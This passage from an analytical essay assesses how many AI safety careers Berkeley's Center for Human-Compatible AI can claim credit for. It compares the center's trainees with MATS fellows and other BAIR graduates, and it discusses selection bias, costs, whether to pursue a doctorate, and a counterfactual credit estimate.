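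Most of the effects that respondents described happened between 2015 and 2018, when the center was new. A student who started there in 2017 was still early in their training by the end of that period. The survey also mainly recorded success stories, and some of the advisers who chose the respondents worked for organizations on the list. It is good evidence that people entered AI safety by many routes before 2020, but it can't show where they learned to do the research.

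### MATS and other Berkeley graduates

MATS publishes more about its alumni than most programs that Thomas-Walters examined. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programs answered a survey. MATS reported that 78% of them were working on alignment, including 29% working independently, and 1.4% were working on making AI more capable. In a later notice, MATS claimed that 80% of all alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly on AI safety or security.

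The 2024 figure is much higher than the center's ten out of 22, but only 46% of MATS's alumni replied, and those who had left the field had less reason to. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, the true share would have been 36%. It was probably well above that, but nobody can tell by how much.

MATS also selects people who are likely to have good outcomes. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program and around 120 received offers, roughly one in 18. According to an unsigned MATS analysis of that round, research skill made up half of the score for applicants to its largely experimental projects. MATS multiplied that part by 0.85 if a person's experience was only loosely related to the projects they wanted and by 0.6 if it was distant. This method probably finds fellows who can start quickly, but it also favors people who already do this kind of work,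 so MATS's results are probably more subject to selection effects than the center's.

Fellows' own answers suggest the same. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have come without pay. MATS asked the fellows in its winter 2023–24 program what they might have done otherwise, and 24% said they might have done alignment research on their own, without a mentor. Another common answer, at 21%, was a job unrelated to alignment at a technology company. Fellows could give more than one answer, so these figures cannot be added up to estimate the program's effect.

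Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the main aim is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, not to find people who would never otherwise have entered it. He argued that fellows would presumably go somewhere better if they could, since a full-time job at a safety organization pays more and is more prestigious. This is a reasonable defense of a 12-week fellowship but would be a weaker one of CHAI, because someone who can get into Berkeley's doctoral program could probably have entered another excellent one.

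The center can also be compared with the wider Berkeley lab, BAIR. Of the 35 graduates in BAIR's 2026 showcase who have no listed tie to the center, none describes their research as AI safety. Three work on keeping robots or vehicles safe, and about five work at least partly on interpreting AI models, auditing them or reducing their harms. Even if all of them are counted, less than a quarter of the 35 work on anything close to safety, compared with 15 of the center's 22 on the looser definition.

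| Group | Usual length | How people get in | Evidence of work on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The center's former trainees | About five years for a doctorate | Berkeley admits students, the center chooses postdocs | 10 of 22 in their latest job |
| MATS fellows | 10 to 12 weeks | About one in 18 applicants in summer 2026 | 78% of 72 survey respondents in 2024 |
| Other BAIR graduates, 2026 | A doctorate | Berkeley admits students | None of 35 describe their research this way |

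The two Berkeley groups studied at the same university and entered a similar job market, so the difference between them is about as clear as this kind of evidence allows. It shows that the center's students are unusual, but it does not show that the center made them so. Students choose advisers partly by subject, and those who wanted to work on alignment would have been drawn to Russell from the start.

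The costs are harder to compare. For its summer 2026 program, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals and travel. That excludes staff, offices and mentors' time. A five-year doctorate lasts more than 20 times as long and must cost far more in total, but CHAI has not published a cost per student, and several organizations help pay for the students. Open Philanthropy paid for Gleave's doctorate, a defense fellowship supports Cassidy Laidlaw, and a cooperative AI fellowship supports Karim Abdel Sadek. Those funders can also claim some credit for what the students go on to do.

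Founding organizations is one area where the center may do better than MATS. Four of its 22 former trainees (Gleave, Emmons, Hendrycks and Gates), or 18%, helped to start an AI safety nonprofit. MATS reports that 10% of its earlier alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. The gap is about two people at the center, and most of its trainees have had longer to found something than MATS alumni.

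Thomas-Walters proposes a fairer test: comparing people who narrowly got into a program with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a large difference 18 months later would probably come from the program. CHAI would find this hard to copy because it has no ranked list of students who nearly came and takes too few postdocs for a reliable comparison. It could instead follow people who were admitted to Berkeley, wanted to work on alignment and chose another university. But a doctorate takes about five years, so the results would come too late for most people to use.

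### Whether to do a doctorate

If fellowships can place people in safety jobs within months, a doctorate needs a stronger justification than it did in 2016. Four fifths of the alumni who answered the 2024 MATS survey had no doctorate, yet most were working on alignment. DeepMind's safety team did not require a doctorate.

The main argument against it is that it would take too long. A student who starts in the fall of 2026 and takes five years will finish in 2031, and DeepMind's safety plan allows for powerful AI by 2030. Kidd objected for a similar reason to choosing MATS fellows partly at random, even as an experiment. He expects AI to match human abilities within a few years and thinks every group of fellows matters.

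The argument for doctoral training is that the field may already have enough beginners. Weronika Żurek, whose review Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that research programs will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. She thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. A 12-week fellowship is too short to make someone a senior mentor. A doctorate may not do so either, but it gives people years to learn which problems are worth pursuing, and it remains the normal route to a professorship.

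Short programs also leave some people without a job. MATS reported that, of the fellows who stayed on for an extension of a 2024 program, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, 17% had not found a job, and 22% were pursuing a doctorate. For the doctoral students, the fellowship was preparation for graduate study or a break from it. One earlier fellow returned to Imperial College London to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project, and another put a doctorate on hold to join Anthropic.

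Gleave and Chan made different choices, though neither seems to have drawn a general rule from his own case. Gleave wrote in his Foresight Institute biography that he was "fortunate" to have been part of the center during his doctorate, but that does not mean he would advise a student to do the same today. Chan left for a job before finishing his degree, and his CHAI biography gives no reason. He had already had years of supervision from Dragan and Russell, so he is not an example of someone who skipped graduate school.

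The right choice probably depends on the job a person wants. Someone who hopes to lead a research group, or to work on a problem that no company will pay for, has good reasons to do a doctorate, but someone who wants to build tests for the next generation of models may lose more from five years away than they gain. The choice in the first year is also less final than it looks, because a doctoral student can leave early if a better opportunity comes up, as Chan did.

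### An illustration

As an illustration, let *N* be the number of former trainees who work on AI safety, and let *p* be the share of them who would have done so without the center. The center can then claim credit for *N* × (1 − *p*) careers. Nobody has measured *p*, the most important number in this calculation.

| Definition of safety work | *N* | Credit if *p* = 0.3 | Credit if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
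| Strict | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Loose | 15 | 10.5 | 3 |

The choice of *p* matters more than the definition of safety work, but the record narrows it only a little. Of the ten people in the strict count, Filan and Turner were working on safety before they came, while Shah and Hadfield-Menell turned to it at Berkeley. There is no clear evidence about the other six. So *p* could be anywhere from 0.2, if none of the six would have gone into safety anyway, to 0.8, if all of them would have. The center's credit would therefore be between two and eight careers.

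Even those limits hold only if the four clearer cases are as simple as they look. Shah might have reached DeepMind by another route, which would raise *p*. Filan might have moved to another subject without an adviser who shared his interest, which would lower *p*. A value near the middle seems most likely, because many of these people probably had some earlier interest and the center probably helped several of them act on it.

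Thomas-Walters points out that a program adds to a field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and the employer would not have found someone equally good. The second condition reduces the center's credit further. If *p* is 0.3 and employers could have filled half of the seven remaining jobs just as well, the credit falls from seven careers to 3.5. This reduction applies less to founders such as Gleave, because there was no vacancy at FAR.AI for someone else to fill. It may apply quite strongly to a junior research job with hundreds of applicants at a large company.

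A head count also gives every career equal weight. Shah helps set the priorities of DeepMind's safety team, so the center's effect on him could matter more than its effect on several people in junior jobs. If he would have worked on safety anyway, the credit the center can claim falls by far more than one tenth.

Open Philanthropy tried to address this problem by weighting each person in its survey by the expected value of their career. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much higher. OpenAI did much better in the weighted results, because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate their employer as a good influence. The advisers who set the weights were guessing, and shortly after the survey several OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic, which could have changed anyone's opinion of what their time at OpenAI was worth.

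The count also leaves out harm. A trainee who makes AI more capable counts as zero, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would subtract that career from the total. A commenter on *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* said they often hear people blame 80,000 Hours, more than any other organization, for the effective altruists who now work on AI capabilities. One could make a similar case against CHAI. Hanlin Zhu works on language model reasoning and has joined OpenAI, and Dennis's generated worlds may be more useful for training capable agents than for making them safe.

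Whether these careers count as harm depends, as with the others, on what would have happened without the center. Zhu was studying AI before he came to Berkeley and would very likely have gone into the industry without Russell as a second adviser, so the center should probably take little of the blame. It would be inconsistent to excuse the center on those grounds but give it full credit for Filan.

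People also disagree about which work does harm. Kidd noted that AI safety researchers still argue over whether RLHF has been good or bad for safety. It made models more obedient and much easier to sell. Some of the center's trainees have worked on learning from human feedback, and a skeptic could count part of that work as harmful, even though the people who did it considered it safety research.
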